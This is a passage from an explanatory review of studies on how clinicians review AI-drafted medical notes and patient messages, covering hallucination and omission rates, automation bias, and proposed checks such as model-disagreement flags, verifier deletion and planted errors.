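By this measure, drafts needed heavy editing. In the first set, drafts written with a basic prompt contained about 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The combined score was 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best methods of adapting the models raised it to 0.14. The drafts scored much higher, 0.58, on broad themes, such as whether a reply included a medical assessment or a plan. These scores are all averages for three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The team tested larger commercial models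 only on the set of 100 messages, which were partly synthetic.

In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

That difference matters clinically, but the method gives it the same weight as a sentence of sympathy that the clinician would not have written. The scores therefore estimate editing work and don't measure how many errors the drafts contain or how many a clinician would catch.

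They may not even predict how much clinicians edit, because the method assumes that a clinician rewrites the draft into the reply she would have written alone. The oncologists in the Boston experiment did not do this, and their edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts. A doctor who sees a reasonable paragraph about diet may send it without thinking of the question about pregnancy, leaving a draft that needs a lot of editing almost unchanged.

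Dartmouth says the team plans to measure how long doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to change 75%, he says, writing from scratch may be quicker.

### Physicians' ratings of their own draft notes

Physicians can identify errors in a draft consultation note because they were present at the consultation. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians to do this during a pilot at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of these drafts with a short form and rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

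| Problem in the draft | Drafts affected | Rated a serious or imminent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one problem in the most serious range. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. At that rate, a doctor with 25 notes a day would see a serious error more than once a day on average.

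The 18% includes only omissions that physicians noticed, usually a few hours after the visit. The form defined an omission as something the physician would have included in her own note, so the standard varied between physicians. Most physicians assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and they may have chosen unusually good or bad ones. Being asked about omissions and hallucinations may also have made physicians check the drafts more carefully than they normally would.

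*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of a single medical group, relied on similar self-audits. The group's clinicians found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, and considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined each note before submitting it. They based their confidence in review on the errors they noticed while reviewing.

### Why edits are a poor count of corrections

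The supplier of the scribe at UC Davis also logged physicians' edits. In the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

A physician may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they did not read it. Many of the 143 unedited drafts were probably fine, because the physicians found no problem in 68% of the drafts they assessed. But Taylor and colleagues have not yet linked the ratings to the edits, so their results do not show whether any draft with a known error went into the record unchanged.

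The amount of editing is also a poor measure of accuracy. Correcting "losartan 100 mg" to "50 mg" changes one word, or about 0.3% of a 300-word note, while rewriting a sound paragraph in the doctor's preferred style can change 10% of the note. The ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes the log covered, but they reported no problem in any of the 26 drafts they assessed. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects taste and habit at least as much as differences in the drafts.

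Some edits add information that the scribe had no access to. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial in the outpatient clinics of an Australian hospital service. In one example, a clinician added instructions for taking an antibiotic before and after surgery. Specialists in chronic disease changed more of their drafts because they added history from the patient's record. One consultant explained that patients hear a general outline of a scan result, but their general practitioner needs the precise terms.

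The study measured a 58% overlap in wording between 21 drafts from the scribe and the final notes. Its abstract reports this as clinicians accepting 58% of the outputs without modification, but the figure does not show how many drafts they filed unchanged. A draft with 99% overlap could still contain the wrong dose.

### What signing removed from dictated notes

To find out which errors review removes, researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed note. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) had all three in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a study of an older technology. They examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician reviewed and signed the result.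 The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared it with the note at every stage.

| Stage | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the physician signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The previous section described the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as the most encouraging result for human review. Transcriptionists accounted for most of that fall, removing 91% of the clinically significant errors. The number of these errors then fell by about half, from 41 in the transcriptionists' version to 21 in the signed one. The 95% confidence interval for this second reduction is wide, at roughly 34% to 64%, even if each error is treated as independent.

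Errors fell by about half, from 41 to 21, when the signing physicians reviewed the notes. Doctors in the experiment with patient messages caught only a quarter to a third, but they had not written the drafts, whereas the signing physicians had dictated the notes themselves. The errors left for the signing physicians had also already escaped one check, so they may have been harder to spot than those in a raw transcript. The drop is a net figure, and physicians added information to 59 notes. If they introduced any new errors, they must have removed more than 20 of the old ones.

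Some errors went uncorrected at every stage. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. In another signed note, a "groin mass" had become a "grown mass".

The clearest sign of careless review is an unfilled blank in a signed note. When a transcriptionist can't make out a word, she leaves a blank surrounded by question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Half of the notes waited nearly a day or longer for a signature, so some physicians may have seen the gap but forgotten what they had said. They could still have deleted the question marks.

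Ambient scribes remove the transcriptionist from this process, so the doctor receives the raw draft and has to do both people's checking. These transcripts had 7.4 errors per 100 words. LLM drafts start out with far fewer errors, but the errors they do contain are more plausible.

### Notes written after reading a chatbot's report

If physicians simply copied an AI's text, their notes should begin to resemble it. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this in a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals. Before their appointment, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

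The researchers then tested whether a classifier could detect from a physician's note whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.57 and a P value of 0.81. Notes for patients who had and had not used the chatbot also showed no significant differences in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment when each was compared separately. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's text.

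The study is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but copying was difficult there. The researchers had physicians read the report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting it into their notes. Physicians spent an average of 15 seconds on it. An ambient scribe, by contrast, puts its draft directly into the note, so the software's wording stays unless a doctor changes it.

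The test could also miss subtler influence. If a physician accepted a wrong diagnosis from the report and wrote it in her own words, her note would look like any other. A classifier that looks for a consistent difference between the groups would be unlikely to detect a few such cases among hundreds of notes. The trial also randomised patients rather than physicians, so if the reports changed how a specialist took histories in general, the notes on both groups would have changed.

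Gaps in the notes weaken the test further. In a later comparison, physicians left the relevant part of the note blank in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The reports and notes agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of all cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. The physicians may have reached the same diagnoses independently, or the reports may have influenced them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which reports were wrong, as in the experiments with planted errors.

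### What clinicians notice and how often they check

Surveys can cover errors that logs don't record. In the Australian trial, 43 of the 100 clinicians answered a questionnaire, and 47% of them reported hallucinations. A fifth of that group said the hallucinations occurred frequently. The invented details included drug allergies, blood pressure, smoking status, and medicines and tests that nobody had discussed.

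The 47% is a share of respondents, and it says very little about the share of notes. The clinicians used the scribe in 7,499 consultations, or about 75 each. If a clinician had a 1% chance of noticing a hallucination in any one note, the chance that she would notice at least one in 75 notes would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^75 ≈ 0.53,

or about 53%. The survey result is therefore compatible with clinicians noticing hallucinations in fewer than one note in 100. This is a rough estimate, because some clinicians used the scribe far more than others and most did not answer.

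The Californian physicians noticed hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts they assessed. The two scribes may have differed in quality, but the Californians also had a form to fill in about each note. The Australians looked back over several months of work and could report only what they had noticed and remembered.

The wording of the question also affects the results. In the Australian survey, 88% of respondents thought the scribe produced a good note. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, which analysed physicians' comments, 28 of the 33 comments about accuracy were negative. People tend to comment on errors they had to fix rather than on sentences that were right.

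One clinician in Australia worried that people would stop checking the notes once they got used to the software, telling Memon and colleagues, "I know that busy doctors don't check things." Another had found unfamiliar material in a note and could not remember whether the patient had said it. This doctor said double-checking could take as long as writing the note. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* also reports that proofreading and editing sometimes offset the time saved.

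In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) asked staff at a Romanian hospital how often they check AI-written text. The team invited 315 physicians, nurses and public health specialists and analysed 126 responses. Fifty-six respondents used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, so the results apply more to general chatbots than to ambient scribes.

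These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. About 30% therefore did not get a full check, though users may have skimmed those or read only the risky parts. The true share checked may be lower than reported, since professionals are generally reluctant to admit signing text they have not read.

Thirty-six of the 56 users (64.3%) had encountered at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had entered the record. Its examples were a wrong drug or dose, an invented finding, and a missing diagnosis or test result. Respondents answered only yes or no, so the survey does not show which of these errors they encountered or how often.

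Users who trusted the software more tended to check less of its output. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and the survey can't show which came first. Users who had found an error said they checked 74.1% of outputs, compared with 63.5% among those who had not. Finding an error may make people more careful, but people who check more also find more errors. Some of the 20 users who reported never finding an error may have signed off on one without noticing.

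The pattern fits automation bias, even though these users were wary of AI text. Their average trust in its accuracy was 44.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 73.2% were concerned about factual errors, but this general concern evidently did not lead them to check every document.

### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes find errors that a clinician has missed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from people who chose to write in. The accounts of errors come from the stories, in which several patients described mistakes in their records that the health professional had not noticed.

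In one case, a summary listed a diagnosis the patient did not have. According to Stanciuc, the test result was "null demyelination", meaning no sign of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis, and the scribe had dropped "null". The patient, a health professional herself, recognised the error and reported it. The hospital eventually corrected the summary and called the mistake a typo. She described the experience as very traumatising.

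This is the same kind of error as the missing "not" in the audits, and a clinician who knew the result could have corrected it in seconds. The case shows that a dangerous error can get through whatever review took place, but not whether the clinician missed the error while reading the summary or never read it.

Other errors Stanciuc describes would be harder for some patients to spot. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. A second left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for a migraine drug. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. The patient in the Prozac case knew which medicines they took, but a patient who had forgotten the instruction about the migraine drug would have had no reason to complain.

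A patient's account can also differ from the notes, with no way to tell which is right. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes did not match their recollection or what they had meant to say. The scribe may have misinterpreted the patient's speech, or the doctor may have understood it the same way the scribe did. If the practice had deleted the recording, nobody could check the notes against what the patient said.

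None of this gives an error rate, because the 44 people volunteered their stories and nobody knows how many AI-written notes they and other patients had read without finding a mistake. Most patients who found a mistake would not know that an AI scribe might have made it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, which could mean that there was no scribe or that nobody told them about it.

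Errors in medical records are also common without AI. In a separate survey for Healthwatch England, about one in four adults had spotted errors or missing details in their health service records, according to Pharmacy.biz's *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. One of the 44 people who wrote in about scribes said a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

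## Tested and proposed changes to clinician review

Clinicians miss many errors when they check a whole draft, so researchers and developers have suggested other ways to organise the check. Experiments with clinicians have tested two of the changes below, flags on doubtful passages and a separate interface for review. Linking drafts to their sources, routinely planting errors and having clinicians write their own notes first have also been proposed, but the evidence for these is indirect.

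One reason to look for alternatives to clinician review is the time it takes. In a pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians assessed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts close to their own standard (4.86, where 5 meant equal) but did not report a significant saving in time. The researchers attribute this to physicians having to verify all of the text because they are responsible for it.

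### Flags where two models disagree

A second model could shorten the clinician's check by judging the claims that the first model accepted, so that the clinician reviews only those on which the two disagree. Masimov and colleagues recommend this for their guideline loop. They have not tested it as a workflow, but their data indicate what it might achieve.

GPT-5.4 rejudged 300 claims that the verifier had accepted, using the same guideline passages, and rejected 11. The internist judged 100 of these 300 claims, including all 11 that GPT-5.4 rejected and 89 chosen at random from the rest.

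| Claims | Number | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) | 3 |
| Undisputed | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) | about 6.5 |
| All | 300 | 100 | 5 | about 9.5 |

A doctor who read only the 11 disputed claims, which make up 3.7% of the text, could find three of the about 9.5 errors. Eleven claims chosen at random would contain 0.35 errors on average. The doctor would still miss about two-thirds of the errors, all of them in claims that both models had accepted.

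These counts are very small. The estimate of 6.5 rests on two errors, and the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from 0.6% to 7.8%. The 289 claims could therefore contain two to 23 errors, so the disputed claims could account for 12% to 63% of all errors. The error rate among disputed claims could also differ widely in another batch, because its interval runs from 9.7% to 56.6%.

GPT-5.4 had marked one of the two undisputed errors as unverifiable, which the researchers counted as agreement. Sending the doctor the unverifiable claims too would have exposed that error, but would also have given her more correct claims to read. The second model costs less than a cent per verdict. Masimov and colleagues did not measure how long a doctor would take to settle each dispute.

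### A test of flags with three clinicians

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a related system with clinicians. It used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score each sentence of an AI-written summary five times, rather than comparing two models, and flagged sentences with a low average score. It also flagged source sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary.

The number of flags depends on a threshold, which the team set using documents whose errors GPT-5, a stronger model, had labelled. They wanted at most 15% of summaries to contain a hallucination without a flag. With 350 labelled documents, a threshold is acceptable if it leaves an unflagged hallucination in no more than 51 of them, because

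(51 + 1) / (350 + 1) ≈ 0.148.

The added ones allow for the next, unseen document. The 15% limit holds only on average, for documents similar to those used to set the threshold, and for errors as GPT-5 labels them. When two clinicians labelled 46 documents themselves, the system flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified.

Flagging possible omissions saves less reading when the source is long. The flags covered 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but 62% of the sentences in one set of hospital records.

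Three of the paper's authors, all clinicians, did 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without. They highlighted important facts missing from each summary and then edited it. Either the clinician or the system pointed out 79.0% of omissions in the reviews with flags and 50.4% in those without.

The 79.0% includes every omission the system flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of omissions with flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

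The flags did not clearly improve the finished summaries either. According to a GPT-5 check of 70 summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups. Each review had about 25 omission flags, and fewer than one in five pointed to an omission that GPT-5 had labelled. The clinicians' own highlights matched those labels even less often, so part of the problem may be disagreement about what a summary should include.

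### Whether flags weaken the rest of the check

A doctor who relies on flags may skim everything else. Suppose the 300 cardiology claims contain 9.5 errors, including three in the disputed claims. Suppose also that a doctor normally catches a third of errors, but catches all three of those if the disputed claims are flagged.

| How she reads | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Everything, without flags | 3.2 |
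| Disputed claims carefully, the rest as usual | 5.2 |
| Disputed claims carefully, the rest half as well | 4.1 |
| Only the disputed claims | 3.0 |

A clinician who read only the disputed claims would avoid nearly all of the work and find about as many errors as in an ordinary check. To find more, she would have to read the rest as well.

Bedi and colleagues found no clear sign of skimming. In reviews with flags, the clinicians edited 51% of the flagged hallucinated sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags did not make them more likely to fix an error. They also found about half of the omissions that the system had missed, similar to the share they found without flags. However, the clinicians were three of the paper's authors, who may read more carefully than a doctor who has used flags for months.

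### Deleting suspected errors before review

Developers can also remove doubtful text before the clinician sees it. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* describes such a system and argues that flags only give busy clinicians more work. In its fastest mode, the system deletes every passage that its verifiers classify as unsupported. Slower modes rewrite some passages, and the verifiers check the new wording.

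Tortus ran the system in the background on more than 150,000 consultations, so clinicians never saw the corrected notes. The company reports that the system removed 92.7% of 193,410 detected hallucinations and raised the share of hallucination-free notes from about a third to 86%. The same verifiers found the errors and judged the corrections, so these figures exclude any errors they missed. About 14,000 detected hallucinations remained, despite the company's assurance that no unsupported content reaches the final note.

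The company acknowledges that deletion may lose "some clinical context" but does not report how many true statements the system removed. In the company's earlier audit, doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes, so at least 57% of those notes had none. However, the verifiers classified only about a third of notes from real consultations as free of hallucinations. The verifiers may be rejecting true statements, or real consultations may lead to more errors.

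In the cardiology experiment, deleting every claim the verifier refuted would have removed 235 correct statements along with 284 hallucinations. Requiring refutation in at least three of the four search set-ups would not have solved this, because 26 of the 75 distinct claims that met this threshold agreed with the guideline.

Deleting a true statement creates an omission. If a verifier wrongly rejects the sentence about the penicillin rash, the doctor receives a note that doesn't mention the allergy. Flagging the sentence instead would draw her attention to it. The software could show deleted text crossed out so that she can restore it, but reading it would use up some of the time saved.

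Withholding whole drafts wastes even more. Bedi and colleagues calculated that meeting their 15% limit by rejecting entire summaries would discard 28% to 84% of them, including many that contained no hallucination.

### Links from the draft to its source

Linking each sentence to its source in the transcript or record would save the doctor from searching for it. She could click on "losartan 50 mg" and see the line where she said it. Some checkers already produce the references such links need. Masimov and colleagues' verifier records the guideline passage behind each verdict, and Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact pipeline quotes the transcript for each missing fact. Neither team measured whether these references help clinicians catch more errors.

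Clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spent about eight seconds per source sentence on reading, highlighting and editing combined. If checking a link also took eight seconds, checking a 25-sentence note would take more than three minutes, and checking 25 such notes would take nearly an hour and a half, so most doctors would probably check only a few links in each note.

A link can also make a wrong statement look right. For the thumb splint, the link would lead to the moment when the clinician suggested it, and the reviewer would have to read on to find the change to a wrist brace. To reveal omissions, software would have to mark passages in the transcript that the note does not cover. The omission flags in Bedi and colleagues' study do roughly that, but with many false alarms.

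### Planted errors in routine work

Much as researchers have slipped known cancers into mammography screening, a hospital could plant errors in live drafts to measure its doctors' catch rate. The rate would also let it estimate how many genuine errors they miss. Suppose that they correct 40 of 100 planted dose errors and, over the same period, 20 genuine ones. If both kinds are equally hard to notice, the drafts contained about

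20 / 0.40 = 50

genuine dose errors, and 30 of them went into the record. With 100 planted errors, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 31% to 50%, so the total could be anywhere from 40 to 65. A doctor who received one planted error a week would need almost two years to reach 100. The method is therefore better suited to assessing a department than an individual.

Omissions are harder to plant than wrong doses, because notes often repeat important facts and the hospital would have to remove every mention.

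Correcting one extra error takes a doctor little time. Most of the work would fall on the staff who prepare and remove the errors. They would also have to stop doctors from acting on an altered draft, for example by prescribing the planted dose before signing the note. Doctors who know about the programme may read more carefully, which is good for patients, but the measured catch rate may then not apply once the planting stops.

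### The clinician writes and the model checks

Nolan and Burke propose that physicians write the note and an LLM reviews it. They argue that physicians who review many AI-written notes may tire and overlook errors. They also fear that physicians will lose diagnostic skill if they stop writing notes, because writing makes them work through the patient's problems. Their study tested only transcription, so it provides no evidence on how well this arrangement works. One likely advantage is that physicians would decide what to include before an AI draft could anchor their judgement.

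The idea of using a model to check a clinician's text predates today's AI scribes. *Learning to Write Notes in Electronic Health Records* (2018) tested a language model on existing notes in which some drug names had been replaced with random ones. The model had the patient's medicines as context and marked improbable words. In most of the examples, it marked only the replaced name. A wrong dose of the right drug would probably be harder to detect this way, because it can look as plausible as the right dose.

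Most errors in clinicians' own notes are omissions, which LLM judges are bad at finding. According to *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), some of these omissions may only reflect differences in style.

A stricter checker might flag too many discrepancies. In 53 of the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked for their benchmark, models graded 345 discrepancies critical, or about 6.5 per note. The doctor would have to consider these after writing the whole note herself, so she could lose most of the time that a scribe saves. Nolan and Burke did not measure this lost time.

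### A separate interface for review

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an interface for physicians to review consultations they did not attend. A Google chatbot interviewed the patient by text, with instructions not to give a diagnosis or personal advice. It then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. The physician later saw the transcript, note and message side by side. She could edit the note and message, then approve the message or request a follow-up consultation.

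Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, the actors repeated each scenario with an early-career physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed all the notes and messages without knowing whether a person or the chatbot had written them. Independent physicians then rated the original and edited versions.

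The reviewers approved the chatbot's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. After their edits, diagnostic quality improved in 6.7% of scenarios and fell in 21.7%. When they edited the early-career physicians' work, diagnostic quality improved in 20%. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this difference could be regression towards the mean, since weaker drafts have more room to improve.

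The independent physicians judged that the reviewers had not edited the chatbot's message appropriately in 43.3% of scenarios, but the researchers found in a qualitative analysis that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. The researchers did not plant errors or calculate the share of errors that reviewers caught.

Reviewing the chatbot's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. Ambient scribes would not bring the same saving, because it comes from the chatbot interviewing the patient. The chatbot's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, and physicians said in interviews that reviewing took considerable effort.

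The experiment can't show whether the interface itself helped, because nobody reviewed the same drafts in an ordinary record system. Reviewing a scribe's note in a separate session might reduce interruptions, but the delay would also give the doctor more time to forget the visit.

### Training and reminders

The reviewers in Vedadi and colleagues' study had no specific training for the task, and the researchers expect that training could improve the results. But in the trial of diagnostic advice in Pakistan, physicians who received flawed recommendations scored lower even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. The training may still have reduced the effect of wrong advice, though the trial could not measure this because it had no untrained group.

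A reminder takes less time than a training course, though the MHRA ranks warnings among the weakest protections. A specific reminder might work better than a general instruction to check the note. Fox and colleagues suggest that their audit of three AI scribes can show clinicians where to focus their review. After a telephone call, for example, the software could remind the doctor to check the note for an invented physical examination. A hospital could test this by showing the reminder to half of its doctors and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.
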